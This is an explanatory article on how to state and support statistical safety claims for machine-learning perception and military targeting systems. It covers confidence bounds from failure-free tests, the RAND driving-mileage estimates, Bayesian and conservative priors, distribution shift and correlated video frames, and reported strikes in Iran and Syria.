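# Statistical safety claims for learned perception and targeting when threats are rare or changing

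## What a statistical safety claim says

A learned perception system is software that detects or classifies objects in sensor data using rules fitted to examples rather than written by hand. Driverless cars use such systems to find pedestrians, and armed forces use them to pick out vehicles in drone video. All of them make mistakes, so the people who build, buy or approve them want to state how rarely mistakes will happen and support this with a finite number of tests. A hypothetical but typical claim is that a recogniser mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target at most once in 10,000 encounters, with 95% confidence.

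Readers can judge that sentence only if they know what counts as a mistake or an encounter, where the encounters come from, and what the two figures mean.

### The parts of the claim

The claim covers only false positives, in which the recogniser reports a civilian vehicle as a target. Because it doesn't cover false negatives, such as an overlooked enemy tank, a recogniser that never reported a target would meet it. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, separate the two kinds of error when they model a driverless car's safety monitor. They find that a log giving only the total number of failures can lead even an assessor who is trying to be cautious to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

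Somebody also has to decide, case by case, what the right answer was. If the monitor brakes the car, nobody sees what would have happened without braking, and a safe stop does not prove that the braking was necessary. Analysts then have to reconstruct what would have happened from the data logged beforehand, and Salako and Muhammad point out that the answer depends on the simulation they use. A log can also show no violation even though the car behaved unsafely. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2025) gives an example in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, where a car must keep two metres away from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps clear, and the car records that it kept its distance.

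An encounter in the invented claim is what reliability engineers call a demand, an occasion on which the system must respond correctly. The choice of demand can greatly change the claimed failure rate. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, describes a warning system that looks for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations, but Pai lets the neural network miss the sign in 10% of single images. The system collects twelve images on the approach and confirms a sign if at least six of them show one, so it misses the sign only if the network misses it in at least seven images. If the misses are independent of one another, that happens on about one approach in 20,000, compared with a failure rate of one in ten when each image counts as a demand.

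The independence assumption is doubtful, as Pai admits. Successive images of one scene resemble each other, and glare that hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the next. Pai uses the assumption only to set the requirement, and insists that engineers verify the finished system on realistic, correlated image sequences. For whole cars, each mile driven usually counts as one demand, and miles are similarly assumed to be independent of each other.

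A trained network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same image, so whether it fails depends on which images the camera happens to capture. The failure probability is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn from stated operating conditions. Pai defines it as the total probability of all the inputs that the network gets wrong. A recogniser therefore has a failure probability only relative to an operating distribution, which describes how often each kind of demand occurs where the system is used.

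An operational design domain is looser than an operating distribution. It is the set of conditions, such as places, speeds and weather, in which a system is approved to work. "Desert, daylight, no rain" is a design domain. The operating distribution also includes how many of the vehicles in that desert are ambulances, buses or pickup trucks, so two armies could use the same software in the same design domain and have very different error rates. The threat distribution is the part of the operating distribution that consists of hazards or hostile actions, including how often each kind occurs, and it is usually the part people know least about.

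"At most once in 10,000" is an upper confidence bound on the failure probability, not an estimate of it. The procedure that produces the bound sets it too low no more than a stated share of the time. A recogniser that made no mistakes in 500 test encounters has an observed failure rate of zero, but 500 encounters are far too few to support a bound of one in 10,000. The next section gives the formula for the number required.

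### What the 95% refers to

People misread the confidence figure more than any other part. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence after a test without failures means that, if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of completing the test without a failure would be at most 5%. The figure describes the test and is not the probability that this particular recogniser is safe.

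Suppose a hundred firms each run such a test on a recogniser whose error rate is very slightly worse than one in 10,000. About five will pass by luck, and those five could advertise the one-in-10,000 ceiling "with 95% confidence", although all five claims would be false. If all hundred recognisers had met that ceiling, every advertised claim would be true, and the stated confidence would still be 95%.

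*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* starts from the statistician Neyman's definition, in which the confidence level belongs to a procedure. The procedure produces intervals that contain the true value in a fixed proportion of repeated samples. The one interval that an analyst has computed either contains the true value or does not. To get a probability that this recogniser is safe, the analyst must add a prior distribution, which describes how likely each failure rate was before the test. Zhao and colleagues call the result "Bayesian confidence" and warn that it means something radically different from confidence in Neyman's sense, although decision-makers use both in much the same way. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found misunderstandings of confidence intervals in every population studied,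 including people with long experience.

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that the 95% describes how often such intervals would be right if all the assumptions behind them were correct. For safety claims, that condition matters more than the philosophy. The remaining 5% accounts for bad luck in the draw of test cases, but not for errors that arise because the test data came from a different desert than the one where the system will be used.

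### Why the evidence comes from tests

Engineers do not normally certify software using failure probabilities. Pai notes that the prevailing guidelines for aircraft software deliberately avoid them and rely on rigorous development instead. The car industry's functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, takes the same approach. Developers write down what each component must do, refine that into a design and then into code, and check each step against the one before. The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

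All this assumes a complete written specification, and perception doesn't have one. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, give the example of recognising a pedestrian. People can specify this partly with rules, but they also need examples, which is why developers turned to machine learning. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes the training data as an implicit specification, though not a mathematically precise one. Salay and Czarnecki don't accept training data as a substitute, because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, while a training set covers only the cases somebody collected, which aren't guaranteed to be representative.

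They also checked how many of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262 would still apply. Without a specification, about half of the methods in each group no longer apply. If a specification exists but engineers cannot interpret the software's inner workings, as with a neural network, three quarters of the verification methods no longer apply, but almost all of the testing methods still do. Perception networks usually have both problems, so the remaining evidence comes mostly from running the system and counting failures. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that machine learning rules out most of the established methods and that safety claims must rely more on evidence from operation.

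One partial solution is Dietterich's proposal to check that a network's output stays close to a straight line between neighbouring training examples, though he adds that the available techniques may not scale. Such a check would catch erratic output between two known examples, but it would not establish that the network correctly labels a civilian van that was not in the training data.

### Average accuracy and dangerous failure

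Most published test results are averages, which are not necessarily failure probabilities. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses as its worked example a safety argument for a traffic cone detector. The evidence for the detector's performance is its recall, the share of real objects it finds, which was 95.66% (2,334 cones found and 106 missed). The sample is large enough to estimate that percentage quite precisely. But the safety argument rightly includes extra uncertainty for what is unknown about the quality of the dataset, because a precise average does not resolve those unknowns.

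An average can also combine errors that differ greatly in seriousness. If 100 of 10,000 vehicles are military, a recogniser that calls every vehicle civilian is 99% accurate and never mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target, which is the error in the invented claim. A recogniser that finds all 100 military vehicles and wrongly flags 100 civilian ones is also 99% accurate, but it mistakes about one civilian vehicle in a hundred for a target, a hundred times the permitted rate.

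An average can also hide poor performance in particular conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained a current object detector on a large public collection of driving images and counted how many people it found in the validation set. It found 65% of them both overall and in clear daylight, 58% on rainy nights, and 5 out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The true rate for fog is very uncertain because the sample is small and some of those people may well have been in the same image. But the average could not have revealed the problem. The 22 made up less than a tenth of a percent of the people in the set, so the overall figure would still have been 65% if the detector had missed all of them.

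These percentages are not the probability that a car will run somebody over, because the car sees a pedestrian in many successive images, and a miss at 80 metres may not matter if the detector finds the person at 60. A recall of 65% is therefore less alarming than it looks, though a recall of 99.9% would also be less reassuring for the same reason.

### Rare, drifting and opposed conditions

Three difficulties stand between a test result and the claim that its author would like to make. They call for different remedies.

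Some failures are rare. In the images that Herd and colleagues used, a truck on a foggy night appears exactly once, and the detector missed it. One example is too few to compute a useful failure rate. In targeting, a civilian bus leaving a besieged town between two armoured columns may be the encounter that matters most, and the test set may contain no example of it. Salay and Czarnecki observe that training sets tend to under-represent safety-critical cases because they are rare. In principle, more testing helps with rare failures, since the world is not changing and the only obstacle is the number of encounters needed.

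Conditions can also change without anyone intending it. A difference between the distribution tested and the distribution met in use is called distribution shift. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that moves to another country, and they treat its failure rates before and after the move as two separate unknowns. A targeting example comes from Minab in southern Iran, where an American cruise missile struck an elementary school on 28 February 2026. At least 168 people died, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. The building had once stood inside a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which relays Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry, reports that the site had acquired separating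 walls, separate entrances and a playground years earlier, but the main targeting database still listed it as a military facility. Although the outdated component was a database, a neural network trained on old pictures of the site would have had the same problem, and further testing on those pictures would not have helped.

An opponent can change the conditions on purpose. A vandal can put patches on a stop sign so that a car's classifier misreads it. A militia that keeps losing its army trucks may switch to farm trucks, and once the recogniser's owner retrains it to find those, it can mistake ordinary farmers for targets. Drift, such as a change in how often there is fog, happens regardless of the detector's weaknesses, but an opponent who finds a weakness will keep exploiting it. A failure that used to occur once in 10,000 encounters can then become the normal result, so its old frequency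 no longer predicts how often it will happen.

### Component failure and system harm

The invented claim is about a recogniser, but people care about whether someone gets killed, and a recogniser can fail without causing harm. In Pai's example, the pilot still looks out of the window for No Entry signs, and the warning system is an extra layer for a distracted crew. A sign the system misses leads to an accident only if the pilot misses it too. Likewise, if human reviewers caught nine out of ten false targets, one mistake in 10,000 encounters would mean one wrongful strike in 100,000. If they approved whatever appeared on the screen, the rate of wrongful strikes would also be one in 10,000.

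Relating a component's reliability to the safety of the whole system is a separate task that developers often skip. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) observe that safety cases for automated driving state requirements for the whole system, while proposals for perception components address only the component, and no argument connects the two. They offer a template for such an argument. Salako and Muhammad say that the reliability targets in their examples are illustrative and not calibrated to a vehicle's hazard rates.

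Harm can also occur when no recogniser has failed. Former military officials and people familiar with the Iran campaign told Albergotti (2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that human analysts were at fault at Minab because they missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. The New Indian Express gives more weight to compressed timelines and reliance on AI-enabled systems, but also says that no available reporting shows an AI system deciding by itself to attack a school. Both accounts rest largely on unnamed sources, and neither describes an error that a test of image recognition would have counted.

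*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an earlier strike, drawing on Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that brought computer vision into targeting. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, named Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. A test of vehicle detection would score the event as a success, because there was a vehicle where the software detected one. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

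## What failure-free tests can show

A recogniser that mistook one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target would still have about a 60% chance of classifying 500 civilian vehicles without an error. The test must be long enough to make such a lucky pass unlikely.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the failure probability and n the number of demands in the test. Assume that p is the same for every demand and that the demands are independent, so that one outcome does not change the chances of the next. The recogniser then handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this last probability is 5%. For any confidence level C, the relation is

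C = 1 − (1 − p)^n

and solving it for the length of the test gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p). With C = 0.95 and p = 0.01, the answer is just over 298, so the tester needs 299 encounters. After 299 independent encounters without an error, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the recogniser fails on at most 1% of encounters. That ceiling still allows 100 errors in 10,000 encounters. The invented claim of at most one error in 10,000 requires 29,956 encounters without an error.

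After n failure-free demands, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability p is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce a table from the industrial safety standard IEC 61508-7 that follows the same arithmetic. Its strictest level covers failure probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, and requires 300,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence or 460,000 at 99%.

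After n trials without a failure, one common practice is to estimate the failure probability as 1/(n + 1), as if the next trial would fail. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial*, calculates that this estimate has a confidence level of only about 63% when used as an upper bound.

A zero-failure test also often fails systems that meet the requirement. If the recogniser's true rate is one error in 20,000 encounters, twice as good as the claim requires, it has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 encounters without an error. A recogniser ten times better than required passes 74% of the time, and to pass 95% of the time it must be nearly 60 times better. A failed test is therefore poor evidence that the recogniser falls short of the requirement, and testers need a way to use results that include some failures.

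### Bounds when failures occur

The reasoning is the same as before. Having seen x failures in n demands, the tester looks for the value of p at which a result of x or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%. For independent demands, the binomial distribution supplies that probability, and the tester solves

Σ (i = 0 to x) [n! / (i!(n − i)!)] p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

for p. With x = 0 only the term (1 − p)^n remains, which is the zero-failure formula again. As an example, Scholz takes 12 failures in 1,600 trials. The observed rate is 0.75% and the 95% ceiling is 1.21%. If the recogniser in the 299-encounter test makes one error, its ceiling rises from 1% to about 1.6%. To get back to 1% with one error, the tester needs 473 encounters in total.

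When p is small and n large, only the expected number of failures matters, m = np, and the Poisson distribution replaces the binomial. It also suits systems for which testers count miles or hours. The tester finds the m for which e^(−m)(1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^x/x!) equals 0.05 and divides it by n. StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals* credits the binomial limits to Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and the Poisson limits to Garwood in 1936. For the one-in-10,000 claim, the Poisson method gives these test lengths:

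| Errors seen | m at the 95% ceiling | Encounters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 77,500 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 105,100 |
| 10 | 16.96 | 169,600 |

The table gives one-sided 95% bounds, which leave a 5% risk that the true failure rate is higher than the bound. A two-sided 95% interval splits that 5% between the two ends, and its upper end after a test with no failures is about 3.7/n. According to StatPages, analysts must choose between a one-sided bound and a two-sided interval before they see the data.

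The textbook method, which adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed rate, fails for rare events. After a test with no failures, the observed rate and its standard error are both zero, so the upper bound is also zero, which would mean the system could never fail. Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, a guide to testing radiation detectors from the US standards institute NIST, warns that this interval can be inappropriate even for fairly large samples. Some statisticians prefer other approximate intervals, whose confidence is right on average across all possible values of p but can be too low at some of them. Scholz objects that this average is no use to someone trying to limit a risk. The exact bounds have at least the stated confidence at every value of p, as long as the assumptions hold.

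### How many miles

The best-known use of these formulas is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report in which Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive to establish its safety from driving data alone. Their human benchmark, the estimated rate at which human drivers have the same kind of crash, was the 2013 American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

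They first asked how far the cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than this. By the rule of three, the answer is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

They next asked how far the cars must drive to estimate the death rate to within 20%. The accuracy depends on the number of deaths counted. With x deaths, a 95% interval extends about 1.96/√x of the estimate to either side, so the analyst needs (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. If the cars kill people at the same rate per mile as human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many deaths, which would take 400 years.

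Finally, the report estimates how many miles it would take to show that the cars are safer than human drivers if they are truly 20% safer. With about 5 billion miles, such a fleet would pass the test only half the time. Raising that chance to 80% requires more than 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Over that distance, there would be about 124 deaths with human drivers and about 99 with the safer cars, and the test has to distinguish these two numbers despite random variation in both. If the cars are only 5% safer, the requirement grows to 215 billion miles.

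Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that these are minimum figures. They treat the human rate as exactly known, although it is only an estimate from one year's deaths and had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. The rate also includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile. Excluding them would lower the benchmark and lengthen the test. The calculation also assumes that deaths are independent, but a single crash can kill several people.

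The required mileage takes fewer years with a larger fleet. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a commentary by Kalra, points out that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in about six weeks. Robotaxi fleets have since made such distances practical, but a fleet of that size is already in public service. The public can then learn from the test how safe the cars have been, but a regulator cannot use it to decide beforehand whether to admit them.

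### Injuries and crashes as substitutes for deaths

One reply to the RAND figures is that nobody needs to wait for deaths, since lesser harm is far more common. In 2013 American drivers had 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The same formulas then give much shorter distances:

| What the fleet must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
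| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than humans, if truly 20% better (80% chance of passing) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock themselves conclude that crash rates are the one outcome for which such comparisons seem possible, though even those may take years.

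The reply is right about injuries and crashes. But using them to estimate deaths requires assuming that driverless cars have the same number of injuries per death as human drivers. Human drivers cause about one death for every 71 reported injuries. Suppose a driverless car halves the injury rate but causes one death for every 30 injuries. It would cause 1.28 deaths per 100 million miles, more than human drivers do, despite its lower injury rate.

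There are reasons to expect the ratio to change. Drunk, distracted and tired drivers play a part in many fatal crashes, so replacing them with software should help. But the RAND report mentions new kinds of crash, such as those that follow a cyberattack, and nobody knows how deadly they would be. Analysts could check the ratio directly only by counting deaths, which would again take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. A low injury rate therefore suggests a low death rate but doesn't put a bound on it. Serious injuries alone would presumably be a better substitute for deaths, but they are rarer than injuries overall, so the test would have to be longer.

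Common events such as crashes also raise the problem of what to count. Deaths are rare, but hardly any go unrecorded. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. That is about 850 crashes per 100 million miles, more than four times the reported rate of 190 for human drivers. But seven of the 11 were too minor for an official report. The other four give a rate of about 310, and with so few events the 95% Poisson interval runs from roughly 80 to 790. Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported, and the RAND report gives 382 per 100 million miles as a better estimate of their true rate. Depending on which crashes are counted, the cars look much worse than human drivers or possibly better.

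### Very low failure rates

Engineers met this problem in aviation long before driverless cars. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Two 1993 papers argued that testing cannot show that software meets such a requirement.

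Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. Seeing a single failure would take, on average, over a million years of testing with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

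*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates how likely a program is to keep running without failure, given how long it has already done so. If it has run for t₀ hours without failure, and the observer had no prior opinion about its reliability, the chance of another t failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half, but the chance of another million is only about one in 1,000. An even chance of a billion more failure-free hours requires a billion already observed. Strong evidence from outside the test would improve these odds, but the paper shows that for very low failure rates, nearly all the confidence would have to come from that evidence.

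Both papers consider whether engineers could get around the limit by repairing faults found during testing and extrapolating from the improvement. The faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so later repairs improve reliability less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, nearly 12 times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli applied a model that extrapolates in this way to six experimental programs and found that the last necessary repair alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing.

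Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. No feasible test can confirm independence at that level, and experiments with less reliable programs have found that versions don't fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite one by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would allow. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard, so an input that defeats one version is more likely to defeat another. The same reasoning applies to perception, since two networks processing images with the same glare may both miss the pedestrian.

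Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that face demands only rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. They doubt that many real systems are like this, and somebody still has to determine whether each answer was right. Littlewood and Strigini write in their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then about the test equipment and the method used to judge which answers are correct.

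In the same article they deny ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, although others often cite them for one. What testing can feasibly show depends on the claim and the budget. The death rate for human driving, 1.09 per 100 million miles, is about 270 deaths per billion hours at 25 miles per hour, so matching it is a far easier target than the aircraft requirement. The one-in-10,000 claim for a recogniser is easier still, because a well-funded programme could collect 30,000 labelled encounters. The difficulty is obtaining encounters that satisfy the formula's assumptions.

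### Changing conditions and correlated frames

Daniels and Tudor reject the assumption that the failure probability stays constant. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. It starts on 1 March 2016, and by the end of 28 February 2020 it has run for 35,040 hours without failure. The rule of three would put its failure rate at no more than about one failure per 11,700 hours, but it fails the next day. A recogniser tested only from March to November could likewise fail in the first snow.

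The example is sound, but the problem lay in the test conditions rather than the formula. The bound applies only to demands drawn from those conditions, which did not include a leap day. Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumption may hold for simple software that keeps no memory of earlier inputs. A trained network that judges single images comes close to this, though the tracking software around it usually keeps a memory. Daniels and Tudor prefer to write better requirements and prove that the software meets them. That approach has worked well for aircraft, but it needs a complete specification, which perception lacks.

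Carmakers also keep changing their software. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists software updates and changing environments among the reasons why it may be unrealistic to assume either a constant failure rate or independent miles. Adding up the miles driven by five successive versions does not bound the failure rate of any of them, unless the maker can show that the changes did not affect that rate.

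The independence assumption causes the most trouble when the test data are video. Suppose a tester films 100 encounters and takes 100 frames from each. The recogniser makes no error in the 10,000 frames, so 3/n gives a ceiling of 0.03%. But suppose the recogniser fails on every frame when the sun is low, which happens in one encounter in 100. Its true failure probability per frame is then 1%, more than 30 times the ceiling. The test still has a 37% chance of including no low-sun encounters and so producing the 0.03% ceiling.

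Survey statisticians usually correct for such clusters with a design effect, 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of frames per encounter and r is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same encounter. With k = 100 and r = 0.5, the design effect is 50.5. Dividing the 10,000 frames by 50.5 gives the equivalent of about 200 independent frames, which raises the ceiling from 0.03% to 1.5%. More frames of the same encounters hardly help, since even 1,000 from each are still equivalent to about 200 independent frames.

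For rare failures this formula is only a guide. It describes how much an average varies, not the chance of seeing no failures. It also needs a value for r, which cannot be estimated from a test without failures. Scholz could check independence for the eight bolts that held the Space Shuttle's rocket boosters to the launch pad because some had failed to drop away cleanly. The 25 failures over 114 launches were spread across launches as independence predicts. It is safer to count each encounter as one demand, which leaves 100 demands and a ceiling of 3%. Even encounters are not fully independent if the same camera filmed them all on the same road in the same week.

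### Fixing, retesting and stopping

Suppose the recogniser makes three errors in a test of 30,000 independent encounters. The 95% ceiling on its error rate is then about 2.6 in 10,000. The engineers add the three cases to the training data, retrain the network and run the same 30,000 encounters again, this time without an error. The rule of three cannot be used on this second result to support the one-in-10,000 claim, because it requires encounters that had no influence on the system. A network that had memorised the answers to these 30,000 cases would also pass.

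Daniels and Tudor compare a program that ran for 10,000 hours without failing with one that failed ten times and whose makers repaired each fault. Neither program has a known defect at the end, but Daniels and Tudor would expect the second to keep failing in new ways. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability. Retraining is an unusually broad kind of fix because it adjusts numbers that the network uses for all its outputs, so a change meant for buses can alter how it identifies vans.

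The tester therefore needs fresh encounters after every change, and Daniels and Tudor say that the count must start again from zero. Even this does not fully protect the bound if engineers can test as many versions as they like. If they test twenty successive versions, each very slightly worse than one error in 10,000 and each on its own fresh set of 29,956 encounters, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To hold the overall risk of a false pass to 5%, the tester could allow each version a risk of only 0.25%, which would double each test to about 60,000 encounters.

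Restarting the count without changing the recogniser is worse, because it discards the failures. A recogniser that errs once in 10,000 encounters will eventually produce 29,956 error-free encounters in a row, after about 190,000 encounters on average. If the tester reports only that final run, the record will show no failures.

Stopping when the results look good has a similar effect, even if the tester reports every error. Suppose a tester plans a zero-failure test of 30,000 encounters, extends it to 47,400 after one error, and extends it to 63,000 after a second, taking both figures from the table of test lengths. Each length is correct for a test fixed in advance, but the extensions give a recogniser at the one-in-10,000 limit three chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 9.4%. Every further extension raises it again. The tester can avoid this by fixing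 the test length and the permitted number of errors before starting, or by using methods that remain valid under continuous checking, which need more data for the same ceiling.

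## Adding evidence from design and earlier versions

The formulas for failure-free tests do not use anything known before the test. They require 275 million miles without a death whether or not the car has an emergency brake that engineers have thoroughly verified. An assessor who knows about the brake will want to count that verification as evidence, and Bayesian inference is the standard way to do so.

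### How a test changes earlier confidence

Suppose a car's death rate is either slightly above the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles or a hundred times lower. After studying the design, an assessor is 90% confident that the car is the safer kind, or odds of nine to one. The car then drives 69 million miles without a death. The chance of this is 99% for the safer kind and 47% for the other. The assessor uses Bayes' theorem to multiply the odds by the ratio of these chances, about 2.1, and gets odds of 19 to one, or 95% confidence.

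The test only doubled the odds, so most of the final confidence came from what the assessor believed before the test. With the same driving record, an assessor who started at 50% would end at 68%, and one who started at 10% would end at 19%.

The starting point matters this much because a record without failures is only weak evidence for one low failure rate over another. A car that kills once in a billion miles has a 93% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and a car that kills once in a trillion miles is almost certain to drive that far without one. The choice between those two rates therefore depends almost entirely on what the assessor believed beforehand. If the record contained a hundred deaths, the rate could be estimated fairly closely, and assessors with moderately different starting points would reach similar estimates.

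In practice the rate could be anything, so the assessor needs a prior distribution over the possible rates. One standard choice when little is known is the uniform prior, which treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With it, the assessor needs 275 million death-free miles to be 95% confident that the car matches the human rate. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, the assessor needs 176 million. The two requirements differ by about 100 million miles, although neither prior contains any information about the car.

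### The least favourable prior

Zhao and colleagues argue that assessors who must state a complete prior add assumptions they cannot justify, and that with few or no failures the conclusion depends heavily on those assumptions. In their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than some engineering goal ε. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence in the claim that the failure probability is at most p.

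After n demands without a failure, the least favourable prior is easy to find. A share θ of the probability lies at or below ε. Since a failure-free record favours low rates, this share gains least from the test if all of it sits exactly at ε. The remaining share, 1 − θ, lies above ε. Any part of it between ε and p would support the claim, so the least favourable prior puts nothing there. It puts the whole remainder just above p, where the claim is false but a failure-free record is as likely as it can be. Bayes' theorem then gives

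posterior confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

For small p and ε, the number of demands needed to reach a confidence C is approximately

n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε).

In their main example, Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate, 1.09 × 10^−8 per mile, and ε a hundred times lower. They give the mileage for θ = 0.9 and θ = 0.1, and the value in between is calculated from the formula. The last column applies the same formula to the recogniser, with a claim of one error in 10,000 encounters and a goal of one in a million.

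| Prior confidence θ | Death-free miles for 95% | Error-free encounters for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 69 million | 7,500 |
| 0.5 | 273 million | 29,700 |
| 0.1 | 476 million | 51,900 |

With θ = 0.5, the test is almost exactly as long as the zero-failure test. High prior confidence cuts it to about a quarter of that length, and an assessor who already has 95% confidence needs no road test. Low prior confidence makes the test longer.

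The method cannot support a claim stricter than ε, no matter how long the test runs, because the assessor has not specified where below ε the failure probability lies. Claims only slightly weaker than ε also require a lot of testing. With θ = 0.9, the method requires more miles than the zero-failure test once p is within about a third of the goal.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much a convenient prior can add to a reliability claim unnoticed. They calculate how many failure-free demands a program must handle before an assessor can give it a 99% chance of handling the next 46 correctly. With a uniform prior, the number is 4,602. It rises to 46,861 when they keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three broad ranges of failure probability and use the least favourable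 prior that agrees with them. The uniform prior's shape within those ranges, though unsupported by evidence, had taken the place of about 42,000 failure-free demands.

The most cautious prior depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable prior for estimating the average failure rate gives overconfident answers when used to bound that rate, and vice versa.

### What one failure does

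Earlier versions of the method covered only failure-free records. Zhao and colleagues extend it to records with failures and find that failures greatly weaken the safety claim. They assume that no car can have a death rate below 10^−15 per mile, since a tyre can burst on a motorway even if the software is perfect. After one death, the least favourable prior usually places the share θ at this floor instead of at ε. A death is almost impossible at such a low rate, so the one that happened is strong evidence against the car being the good kind.

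With θ = 0.9 and one death, the method requires 3.88 billion miles to support a rate of 4.12 × 10^−9, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. With 43 deaths, the method requires 78.9 billion miles to support a rate of 8.72 × 10^−9, compared with 6.4 billion under the uniform prior.

Suppose the car in the table's first row kills somebody just after its 69 million miles. By the same formula, it must drive about another 1.5 billion miles without a death to get back to 95%. If the floor were 10^−12 instead of 10^−15, it would need about 850 million. The floor makes almost no difference until a death occurs, so an assessor may not have thought hard about it before then.

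Salako and Muhammad (2026) show that confidence in a safety monitor can depend heavily on whether false alarms and missed hazards are counted separately. If the assessor sets a minimum only for the two error probabilities combined, a single failure reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no amount of further testing restores it. This happens because the assessor has not ruled out that a good monitor never gives a false alarm, in which case one false alarm would prove that this one is not good. Setting a separate minimum for each kind of error makes recovery possible. But after 900 billion failure-free classifications and one failure, recovery takes about 10 trillion more, roughly a thousand times as many as an analysis that ignores the type of error would require. When a log does not record the type, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible split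 between false alarms and misses and using the lowest result.

They also respond to an earlier criticism that the method can be less cautious than a model that treats a car's operating conditions separately. They answer that the guarantee of caution holds only for the evidence and statistical model the assessor used, and does not account for detail the assessor left out.

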